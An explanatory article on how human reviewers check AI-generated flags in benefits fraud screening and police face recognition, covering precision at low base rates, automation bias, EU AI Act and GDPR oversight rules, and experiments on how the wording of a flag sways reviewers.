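# Human review of AI flags: presenting model output as a candidate and protecting reviewers who dismiss it

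## What a flag is, how often it is wrong and what the reviewer is for

Human review of AI flags means having a person check the cases an AI tool has singled out before an institution acts on them. Benefits agencies use such tools to look for fraud in claims, police forces to match faces in camera footage, and hospitals to spot patients who may soon deteriorate. The tool sorts far more cases than any staff could read, so the reviewer looks only at the small share it picks out. Institutions use reviewers because the tool makes mistakes and each mistake affects someone, such as a family whose payments stop or a man arrested because he looks like someone else.

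Human review is useful only if the reviewer can tell a wrong flag from a right one and is free to reject it. Both conditions are harder to meet than they seem, partly because a tool with fairly low error rates can still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### The path of one claim

Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims, including one from a woman who says she lives alone and asks for help with her rent. The office uses a statistical model fitted to past claims with known outcomes. The model uses the fields of her claim, such as address, declared income and household size, to compute a score from 0 to 1, say 0.83. The score ranks her claim by how closely it resembles past fraudulent ones. It would be a probability of fraud only if about 83% of claims with that score turned out to be fraudulent, and in the example below the share is far lower.

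A score has no effect until somebody picks a threshold. The office picked 0.80, so every claim that scores 0.80 or higher gets a flag, which is an output that marks a case as needing attention. If the office had picked 0.85, nobody would have looked at this woman's claim. The threshold is a management decision about workload and which errors the office prefers.

Her claim is now a candidate, which is a flagged case that nobody has yet tested against independent evidence. The office assigns a reviewer to check the flag and confirm or dismiss it. The reviewer's main job is to look for corroboration, which is evidence that the model did not already use. If the model flagged her because a second adult's name appears at her address, rereading the same address record adds nothing. A tenancy agreement might add something, and so might a phone call in which she explains that the previous tenant never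 changed his registration.

A dismissal is a reviewer's decision that a flag does not warrant action. It is one kind of override, which is any decision contrary to a system's output. Opening an inquiry into a claim that the tool had let through would be another. If the reviewer confirms the flag, it usually goes to a recipient, such as a manager, a judge hearing an appeal, a police officer or another agency. At some point in this process, an authorised person has to reach a finding, which is an evidence-based conclusion that the office may act on. The office should decide to stop payments or ask for money back only after that finding. In a small office the reviewer may also have the authority to make findings, but confirming that a flag deserves action is still a separate step from finding that someone committed fraud.

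Corroboration also has to test a flag's conclusion, because the facts behind the flag can be accurate even when the conclusion is wrong. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hand-written rule that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule involves no machine learning and anyone can read it, yet it may discriminate against women on maternity leave. If an office used a rule like that to raise flags, a reviewer could verify from the record that someone had been unemployed for seven months and still confirm a flag that is wrong.

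Rystrøm and colleagues also describe an older way of sorting government systems, by whether they suggest a judgement to an official, make part of it for the official or replace it. A flag is formally only a suggestion, but its effect in practice depends on the reviewer. An office whose reviewers confirm nearly every flag has handed the judgement to the tool, regardless of its written procedures.

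Outsiders can rarely see this part of the process. Canada published its first register of federal AI systems in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries. The entries contained plenty about technical capabilities and efficiency but systematically obscured the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to run the systems. The study covered the entries and did not include visits to the offices, so a department with a thin entry may still have a careful review process, but a citizen can't tell from the register.

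### How often a flag is wrong

Now take all 100,000 claims, and suppose that 1% of them are fraudulent. This is the base rate, the share of all cases that truly have the condition the tool looks for. It gives 1,000 fraudulent claims and 99,000 honest ones. The tool catches 80% of the fraudulent claims, which is 800, and misses the other 200. It also wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims, which is 4,950. So the office has 5,750 flags, and the share of them that are right is

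800 / (800 + 4,950) = 13.9%.

That share, about one flag in seven, is the tool's precision. Going by the flag alone, the odds are about six to one that the woman who asked for help with her rent is honest.

The tool has a high overall accuracy even though most of its flags are wrong. It sorts 94,850 of the 100,000 claims correctly (the 800 frauds it flags and the 94,050 honest claims it lets through), so its vendor could truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 95%. But nearly all of those correct results are honest claims, and a tool that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. The accuracy figure is therefore almost no help to a reviewer judging a particular flag. The 5% false positive rate is just as easy to misread, because someone may conclude that 95% of flags are right. The rate means that the tool flags 5% of honest claims, and 86% of its flags are wrong.

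The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of true cases that the tool flags and *f* for the share of other cases that it wrongly flags, is:

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the tool runs, the odds that a given claim is fraudulent are 1 to 99. A fraudulent claim is 16 times as likely to get a flag as an honest one (80% against 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 16. The new odds are 16 to 99, which is a probability of 13.9%, as before. A flagged claim is much more likely to be fraudulent than a claim picked at random (nearly 14% against 1%), but the probability is still low because so few claims are fraudulent to begin with.

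The same tool's precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, 64% of the flags would be right. If only one claim in a thousand were fraudulent, the tool would produce 5,075 flags, of which 80 would be right, a precision of 1.6%. A vendor's precision figure from one region or kind of benefit therefore may not hold elsewhere, even if the software is identical and works equally well.

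Moving the threshold also changes the number of errors, but no setting of an imperfect tool eliminates both wrong flags and missed frauds. Suppose a stricter setting caught 60% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones. The office would have 1,590 flags with a precision of 38%, and it would miss 400 frauds instead of 200.

Reviewing 5,750 flags at 20 minutes each takes about 1,917 hours, or some 274 seven-hour working days. The office spends 1,650 of those hours reviewing flags on people who have done nothing wrong.

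A real office seldom knows its own base rate, because it learns about fraud mostly by investigating, and it may investigate mostly what the tool flags. If the office then counts every flag a reviewer confirms as detected fraud, the tool's recorded precision is the rate at which reviewers agree with the tool.

### What the reviewer changes

A good reviewer who rejects 90% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the true ones would reduce the 5,750 flags to 720 true cases and 495 false ones. A reviewer who mostly goes along with the tool, rejecting 10% of the false flags and 2% of the true ones, would leave 784 true cases and 4,455 false ones.

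| | True cases left | False cases left | Precision | Share of flags dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 800 | 4,950 | 13.9% | 0% |
| Reviewer who rejects 90% of false flags and 10% of true ones | 720 | 495 | 59% | 79% |
| Reviewer who rejects 10% of false flags and 2% of true ones | 784 | 4,455 | 15% | 9% |

The compliant reviewer may have spent the same 1,917 hours but raised precision by only about one percentage point. The good reviewer confirms 90% of the flags that are fraud and 10% of those that aren't, so a confirmation multiplies the odds of fraud by nine. For the compliant reviewer, those rates are 98% and 90%, so a confirmation multiplies the odds by less than 1.1 and the office is paying for reviews that add little evidence.

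A high dismissal rate can be correct. The good reviewer dismissed 4,535 flags, nearly four in five, and a reviewer who made no mistakes would have dismissed 86%. A manager who saw only the good reviewer's dismissal rate might suspect carelessness or bias against the software. If the manager required reviewers to confirm at least half of all flags, they would have to confirm 2,875, and at least 2,075 of those would be honest claims.

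The dismissal rate does not prove that a reviewer is good, either. Somebody who dismissed 79% of the flags at random would match the good reviewer's rate, but the precision of the remaining flags would still be 13.9%. To tell the two reviewers apart, the office needs to place cases with known right answers, called seeded cases, in the review queue.

A confirmed flag can also still be wrong. Of the 1,215 claims the good reviewer confirms, 495 (41%) are honest. An office that treated confirmation as proof would wrongly stop payment on all 495. A second reviewer of the same quality would raise the precision to about 93%, but only if the two did not tend to make mistakes on the same claims. That condition is hard to meet when both read the same file, and harder when the second can see what the first decided.

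The good reviewer let 80 real frauds go, against 16 for the compliant one, but also released 3,960 more honest claimants from the process, roughly 62 for each extra fraud missed. Whether that is a good trade is a judgment that depends on what a missed fraud costs and what happens to the people the office wrongly pursues. An office that counted only frauds caught would rate the compliant reviewer higher. Neither reviewer can catch the 200 frauds that the tool never flagged, because those claims never reach them.

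### Trusting the output too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Agreeing with a tool is not bias when the evidence supports its output. A reviewer shows the bias if they read the tenancy agreement, which plainly names one tenant, and still confirm the flag because they assume there must be a good reason for it. The compliant reviewer in the table produces the pattern we would expect from automation bias, but the pattern alone does not establish the cause, since exhaustion or fear of a reprimand would produce the same numbers.

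The opposite error is unwarranted distrust of algorithms, often called algorithm aversion. A reviewer makes it when she rejects output that the evidence supports because a machine produced it, or because the machine was once wrong. If she dismissed 95% of flags without reading them, she would keep 40 of the 800 true cases and about 248 false ones. Precision would stay at 13.9% because, again, her decisions would not depend on the evidence. She can start from doubt without making this error. When six flags in seven are wrong, a reviewer who expects the next one to be wrong is well calibrated, as long as the evidence in the file can still change her mind.

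A reviewer who distrusts the tool may redo all of its work, which can look like diligence. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe the trade-off between automation bias and doing everything oneself as a main concern of research on automation. They ran four workshops in which people with a background in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many set out to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using what they knew of the system's strengths and weaknesses, or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were small and qualitative, and the participants were checking grades, whereas a benefits reviewer sees only claims that a tool has already marked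 as suspect. She cannot skip the easy ones, because somebody's rent depends on each. Still, the workshops suggest that telling reviewers to check everything carefully does little good if they don't have time to do it.

To avoid both errors, a reviewer needs to meet four requirements that Faas and colleagues adopt from earlier work by Sterz and others, who hold that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if all four are met. She needs causal power, the means to intervene, which in the benefits office includes being able to close a flag so that it stays closed. She needs epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise a wrong output, which requires the claimant's file and some idea of how often the tool errs. She needs self-control, meaning that she is in charge of what she is doing, which she may not be by the fortieth flag of a long day. She also needs fitting intentions,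 the motivation to do the job properly. An employer can undermine that motivation without changing the software, by making dismissals risky for the people who sign them.

The list is demanding, and human oversight often fails in practice. Several of its items nonetheless have close relatives in European law.

### What European law requires of the review

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, such as the benefits office, who use it.

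Article 14 is about how a provider builds the system. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on that output ("automation bias" in the article). They must also be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A reviewer must therefore be able to dismiss a flag. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. That rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities where it is deemed disproportionate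 under EU or national law.

Article 26(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A clerk who can confirm a flag with one click but needs a manager's signature to dismiss it has authority only to confirm, and it is hard to see how that satisfies the paragraph. Neither provision covers what may happen to a reviewer after she overrides the system, so protection from discipline has to come from elsewhere.

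The AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still have 40 flags to review in a morning. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine what it means to write this psychological concept into law, and conclude that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer largely controls the context. Enforcement is also difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing does not easily fit a requirement for effective human oversight. It also lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already enforce similar but less specific rules on human involvement.

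The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but are not yet in force because an amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. Its recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national frameworks. The final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I. Both dates cover Article 14, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page lists the same dates for the deployer's duties. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists access to essential services among the Annex III fields, so the earlier date probably applies to a tool that screens benefit claims.

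An office that already runs such a tool may have longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies today. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's rent support is plainly such a decision. There are exceptions, for instance where a national law authorises the automated decision and contains suitable safeguards. An office that relies on none of them needs a reviewer so that the decision is not solely automated.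 If the reviewer confirms every flag, the office has a weak defence against a claimant who argues that the decision was solely automated.

Article 22 may change. It is now a prohibition with limited exceptions, and a European Commission proposal would weaken it, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped that change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on the wider package. Negotiations with the European Parliament begin only once its members have settled their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 stays as it is until the Council and Parliament agree on a new text.

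## Wording and displaying the output as a candidate

A reviewer first meets a flagged claim as a few lines on a screen, and those lines can sway her before she opens the file. Suppose the benefits office kept its vendor's standard message. The woman who asked for help with her rent then appears in the queue under a red banner:

> FRAUD ALERT: HIGH RISK (0.83)
> Claimant is not living alone.
> Recommended action: suspend payment.
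> Model accuracy: 95%.

This message presents a candidate as a finding. It recommends an action, quotes the accuracy, prints the score, gives a single explanation, and uses red and the flat verb "is". The tool's known errors are listed in a manual instead of in the message. The office can reverse all of these choices without changing the model. Researchers have tested most of them in experiments, though with crisis calls, tissue samples, faces and fingerprints rather than benefit claims.

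### Describing a feature or recommending an action

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on medical emergencies, distinguishes two kinds of support. Recommendation-driven support offers users a solution, while information-driven support helps them combine information and assess hypotheses. When reviewing an AI flag, "Suspend payment" is a recommendation, while "The address register lists a second adult" is information that the reviewer still has to interpret.

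Some of the evidence that this choice changes decisions comes from a 2021 online experiment. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and the researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

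One group decided without AI. The other four each saw output from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, in one of two wordings. Adam and colleagues had used only 2,000 short example sentences to deliberately bias one version so that it suggested calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. The prescriptive wording was of the form "our model thinks you should call for police help", and the descriptive wording was "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence".

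The table gives odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each ratio is the odds that a participant called the police when the model's output pointed toward calling them, divided by the odds when it did not. A ratio of 1 means the output had no influence.

| | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
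| Clinicians | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
| Non-experts | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

For example, a clinician who would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases (a figure chosen only for illustration) has odds of calling of 3 to 7. A biased recommendation multiplies those odds by 2.82, which raises the rate to about 55%. With a biased flag, the rate is about 27%, and the difference from 30% is not statistically significant.

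The biased model's recommendations also biased participants' decisions. Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts were more likely to send the police to African-American or Muslim men. With the recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. For non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. With the descriptive flag, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

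These effects are large, but they come from people reading vignettes online with nothing at stake. The odds ratios measure how far people followed the model, not whether they chose correctly. Participants in the prescriptive groups saw a recommendation on every call, whereas those in the descriptive groups saw a message only when the model flagged a risk of violence, so some of the difference may come from how often the model's output appeared.

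"Risk of violence" is also still a conclusion about a man, just as "risk of fraud" is a conclusion about a claimant. The benefits office can instead name the record that triggered the flag, such as a second name on the register, because a reviewer can check whether the name is there and then ask why. Adam and colleagues did not test wording that literal, so this suggestion extends their result.

### Whether plainer wording weakens the useful flags

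Plain wording that makes people ignore bad flags may make them ignore good ones too. The results for the unbiased model are a partial test of this. Clinicians still responded to its descriptive flag, with an odds ratio of 1.57, though much less than to its recommendation. The illustrative clinician who starts at 30% would go to 40% with the flag and 54% with the recommendation. For non-experts, the odds ratio for the flag was 1.18, with an interval that includes 1, so plain wording may well make them ignore good flags.

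With plain wording, clinicians followed the good model and not the biased one, but this may not mean that the wording helped them tell the two apart. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have called for the police more often than clinicians thought reasonable. The two intervals also overlap, so some of the difference may be chance.

The objection matters less in a review queue than it might elsewhere, because the benefits reviewer looks at every flag, however dull the wording. Most of the tool's contribution is selecting claims for her to review, and the claims it selects are already more likely to be fraudulent than the rest. If an emphatic banner makes her more suspicious still, she is counting the same output twice as evidence of fraud.

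On a hospital ward, by contrast, a nurse may never look at a patient if the alert is too mild to notice. The designer can stress the need to check the patient while leaving the diagnosis and treatment open, as in "See this patient within 15 minutes: breathing rate has risen from 16 to 26 since noon."

### Stating the error rate or the accuracy

The line "Model accuracy: 95%" is true of the office's tool, but it covers every claim the tool sorts. The reviewer needs the accuracy of the flags, and about one flag in seven is right. The office must then decide whether to present that figure as a success rate or a failure rate.

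Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, ran three experiments in which participants played clinicians and classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled each of the first 60 images, and 10 of its labels were wrong, always on the same type of image. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI. Vicente and Matute had used the same task in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), where students with the AI made an average of 2.21 mistakes on the ten images it mislabelled, against 0.69 for students without it.

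In the first new experiment, some students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and a third group read neither. In the other two experiments, some adults recruited online read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and others did not. The third experiment also had a group who read the warning but worked without AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of image that the AI got wrong. The figures for experiment 2 are averages of two subgroups.

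| Experiment | Group | People | Errors, first 60 images | Errors, last 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told neither | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | Warned | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Not warned | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | Warned | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Not warned | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warned, no AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

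Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error works better than emphasising accuracy. The averages in experiment 1 fit this conclusion, but the difference between the two phrasings was not significant (p = 0.997 in the second half of the AI phase). The only reliable difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given neither figure, and it appeared only in that half. The effects were also modest, with group membership explaining about 4% of the variation in errors (partial eta squared = 0.043) and the warning in experiment 2 explaining about the same (0.039). This is fair evidence that stating the error rate works better than giving no figure, but weak evidence that it works better than giving the equivalent accuracy figure.

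In the third experiment, warned participants made almost as many errors as unwarned ones while the AI was on, and about eight times as many as people working alone. The warning did seem to help once the AI was off, when the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used it, but the unwarned group did. The simulated AI helped on another type of image that it labelled correctly, where the error rate was 13% for people working alone and 5% and 3% for the two assisted groups.

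People can also know roughly how often a tool errs and still follow it. In experiment 1, the students who had read no figure gave the best estimate of the AI's error rate (22%; the actual rate was just under 17%), yet they copied its mistakes most often. Reviewers can't tell from a percentage which outputs are wrong. If the office knows that its tool makes mistakes about former tenants who never changed their registration, it should note this on the flag where it applies.

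Warnings can also make people too distrustful. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and others in which people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. A warning should therefore match the tool's measured performance.

### Showing a score, a band or no number

A reviewer may take the "0.83" in the banner for an 83% chance of fraud. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested how scores affect people comparing faces. They showed each of 149 online participants a robber's face from a surveillance camera and three candidates, all presumably innocent, with randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On average, participants rated the candidate scored 98 as most similar to the robber (4.21 on a seven-point scale) and the one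 scored 84 as least similar (3.20).

But the scores did not change whom people picked. Of the 110 who identified someone, almost exactly a third chose each candidate. The candidate with the top score was also always listed first, so position may explain part of the score's effect on the ratings. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, changed the range of the scores that fingerprint-search software attached to its candidates and found that this did not affect professional examiners.

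Scores may therefore do less harm than one might fear, at least to final decisions about faces and fingerprints. But neither study gives a reason to show them, and the office can work out how badly the 0.83 misleads. The first threshold was 0.80. Suppose the stricter setting considered earlier, which caught 600 frauds and wrongly flagged 990 honest claims, corresponds to 0.85. The flags then fall into two bands:

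| Score | Flags | Fraudulent | Share that is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or higher | 1,590 | 600 | 38% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 4,160 | 200 | 4.8% |

The woman's score puts her in the lower band, where about one flag in 21 is right. The average for all flags, one in seven, overstates the chance that her flag is right by a factor of nearly three. Bands are therefore useful, provided that each is shown with its measured rate. A label such as "medium risk" would mislead reviewers about a group in which 95% of people are honest.

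The rate has to come from an audit in which the office fully investigates a random sample of flags, including those that reviewers dismissed. The sample need not be huge. If an audit of 600 flags in the lower band found 29 frauds, the true share would probably lie between about 3% and 7%, a range narrow enough to distinguish it from one in seven. If the office publishes the figure, a reviewer who reads "1 in 20" on flag after flag may begin to dismiss them unread, even though the band contains 200 real frauds.

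Stewart and Kukucka's most cautious proposal is to hide computer-generated scores from the person comparing the faces. They also suggest showing the scores only after that person has recorded a decision.

### Showing one match or a ranked list

Face recognition software can present a single pair of photographs with a verdict, or a list of candidates. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied the single verdict. In 2019 they gave 376 volunteers a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces and asked how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. Some booklets had no labels, and the others labelled each pair "same person" or "different people". The volunteers believed these labels came from a computer or another person. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of the volunteers who saw labels and "different people" for the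 other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

| Label | True matches accepted | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

Howard and colleagues wanted to know whether the labels distracted people from the faces or changed how much resemblance they demanded. Signal detection theory separates the two. With *H* for the share of true matches accepted, *F* for the share of false ones and *z* for the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, a person's sensitivity and criterion are

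*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means that someone is better at telling matches from non-matches, and a higher *c* means that they need more resemblance before they accept a match. Sensitivity (*d′*) barely differed between the labels (1.24 for "same person" and 1.38 for "different people", with overlapping intervals), but the criterion (*c*) rose from 0.05 for "same person" to 0.27 for "different people". The volunteers could tell faces apart about as well with either label, but they accepted a match on less resemblance when the label was "same person".

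Overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 75%, so a police force that tracked only accuracy would have missed the change. But a volunteer's "yes" became weaker evidence, multiplying the odds of a true match by only 2.9 after a "same person" label, compared with about 3.7 without a label (70% divided by 19%). Labels had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a computer or a person, although volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's.

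Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) later found, in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, that the bias grew when the faces were masked. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes that study as a replication of the 2020 result, and adds that software can help people catch rare mismatches but can also bias them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people also rely more on the software when they are rushed. A label seems to matter most when the image is poor or the reviewer is in a hurry, conditions that are common in police work and at borders.

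A list of candidates avoids presenting a single verdict, but it puts the candidates in an order. In Dror and Wertheim's first experiment, 23 qualified fingerprint examiners made 55,200 comparisons, believing that they were doing normal casework. For each of 160 marks, they received a list of 10 or 20 candidate prints. Some lists contained the true match, which the researchers had placed at or near the top or the bottom.

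Examiners spent longest on the true match when it was at the top of the list. Its position had no overall effect on how often they missed it, which was 26% to 31% of the time. But when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss it lower on the list. False identifications clustered in the first two places, though this evidence is limited because there were only 49 of them, or 12 after Dror and Wertheim removed probable clerical errors. Software also puts the most similar prints first, so some of the clustering may reflect real resemblance. In the 20-candidate lists that contained the true match, however, all four false identifications were of prints ranked above it.

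A list also suggests that the right answer is in it. Nearly three quarters of Stewart and Kukucka's participants identified one of the three innocent men in the scored task as the robber. The researchers recommend reminding users on screen that the perpetrator may be absent, and showing the candidates one at a time in shuffled order. Some fingerprint examiners have also proposed shuffling.

If the benefits office's software sorts claims by score, a reviewer who starts each morning at the top of the queue soon learns that the first claims are the suspicious ones. Shuffling the claims removes that cue and has no drawback unless some of them have deadlines.

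### Choosing colours and verbs

There is little direct evidence about the effect of colour. Howard and colleagues printed "same person" on green and "different people" on orange, and Vicente and Matute used orange for positive and blue for negative, so neither experiment can separate the effect of the colour from that of the words. The argument against the red banner is that red usually means danger or error, while most flags in this queue concern honest people. The office should give every flag the same neutral colour and keep bright colours for things that are certain, such as a deadline.

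Verbs are easier to judge, because a reviewer can ask whether the software can establish what the sentence asserts. It can establish that a register "lists" two adults or that two figures "differ", but not that a claimant "is not living alone" or that it has "detected" fraud. For faces, it is accurate to say that the software rated two photographs as similar, but "match" claims more than that. Howard and colleagues did not test milder labels such as "possible match", so the size of the benefit is unknown.

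A flag needs carefully chosen verbs even when it includes a written explanation. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and online participants made tutoring decisions, some with AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion were wrong more often than people who saw none, whether the suggestion came as a bare label, with written reasoning or with highlighted passages. When a wrong suggestion came as a bare label, tutors followed it 66% of the time and online participants 76%. The flag should therefore show the two records that disagree and leave out any paragraph arguing that they amount to fraud.

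### Placing the label beside the output or in a manual

The vendor's manual covers the tool's limits, but a page that a reviewer read during her induction is unlikely to have much effect. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, participants read a warning on screen immediately before a task of about 15 minutes, and it made almost no difference while the AI was on. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people followed on-screen labels despite instructions to ignore them.

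This is only indirect support for putting the caveat beside the output, since none of these experiments compared the two positions. Anyone who sees an identical caveat on 40 flags a day will also stop reading it. The office can reduce this problem by keeping the caveat short and specific to the flag, with the rate for that band and the usual innocent cause for that kind of discrepancy. The audit method and the full list of known errors still belong in the manual. Even a prominent label can't make people follow it, and police officers have ignored the words "investigative lead" on face matches.

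### The rewritten flag

With these changes, the reviewer would see the following in plain black text:

> Candidate for checking. Nobody has tested this flag yet.
> The claim form lists one adult at this address. The address register lists two.
> In last year's audit, 571 of 600 flags in this band were not fraud.
> Common innocent cause: a former tenant who has not changed his registration.
> Look for evidence outside the register, such as the tenancy agreement or a call to the claimant.
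> Your decision: No action needed / Open an inquiry / More evidence needed

| Old wording | New wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Fraud alert", in red | "Candidate for checking", in black | The heading gives the status of the claim, and fraud is only a hypothesis |
| "High risk (0.83)" | "571 of 600 flags in this band were not fraud" | A reader can mistake the score for a probability, and the count states the risk of error |
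| "Claimant is not living alone" | "The address register lists two" | The reviewer can verify an entry in a register |
| "Recommended action: suspend payment" | "Look for evidence outside the register" | The instruction asks for corroboration, and only a finding can justify stopping payment |
| "Model accuracy: 95%" | Removed | The figure describes all claims and is no help with this one |
| Known errors in the manual | "Common innocent cause" | The reviewer gets a second hypothesis while she is looking at the first |

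The three decisions should take equal effort. If "Open an inquiry" needs one click and "No action needed" needs a written justification, the layout favors opening an inquiry even though the wording is neutral.

The new flag also leaves out the claimant's history, such as an overpayment five years ago. Stewart and Kukucka gave participants a second task, which showed three innocent faces with random biographical details. Of the 84 people who identified someone as the robber, 51% chose the man with supposed convictions for similar crimes, 26% chose the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time, and 23% chose the one with a military past. These details affected identifications more than the scores had, though the two tasks used different faces. If an old overpayment is relevant to a claim, the reviewer can find it in the file.

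Other institutions can use the same pattern of status, observation, measured error, innocent cause and next check. A label for a face search might read: "Candidate for checking. The software rated this photograph as similar to the person in the footage. That person may not be in the database. Lookalikes are common in large databases. Look for evidence of where the man in the photograph was at the time." An institution that has never audited its flags has no measured error to report and should instead write, "Nobody has measured how often these flags are wrong."

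## Keeping the candidate status attached as the flag is passed on

The rewritten flag only helps people who see it, and most of those who later rely on it never open the reviewer's screen. Suppose the reviewer opens an inquiry into the woman's claim and leaves a note for the fraud team: "Register lists second adult, cause unknown." A team leader summarizes the week's referrals for the housing department, and the note becomes "undeclared second adult". The housing department's form has a box marked "fraud: yes/no" but no box for who checked what, so a clerk ticks "yes". A month later, an official deciding about her tenancy sees the tick and assumes the benefits office investigated.

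A candidate became a finding in this chain without anyone lying or gathering new evidence. The same thing has happened repeatedly in police face recognition, where it is better documented than in most fields. An officer submits a probe image, which is a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns the most similar faces in a database. It returns lookalikes even if the person is not in the database. For that reason, police policies have long called the results "investigative leads", which is another name for candidates.

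### How often police treat a lead as proof

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined whether officers respect that label. Its reporters used government contracts, media reports and public records requests to identify 75 US police departments that use face recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, and 23 of those gave enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. Police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" in one report, and claimed in another that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a suspected thief.

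The result counts departments, so one with a single uncorroborated arrest among many careful ones is still among the 15. We therefore can't conclude that two thirds of arrests after a match were uncorroborated. The sample isn't random either, since 35 of the 75 departments shared no records. If all 17 departments with thin records had corroborated every match, the share would be 15 out of 40, or 38%, which is still high for a practice that most of the written policies forbid. If all 17 had made at least one uncorroborated arrest, it would be 32 out of 40, or 80%.

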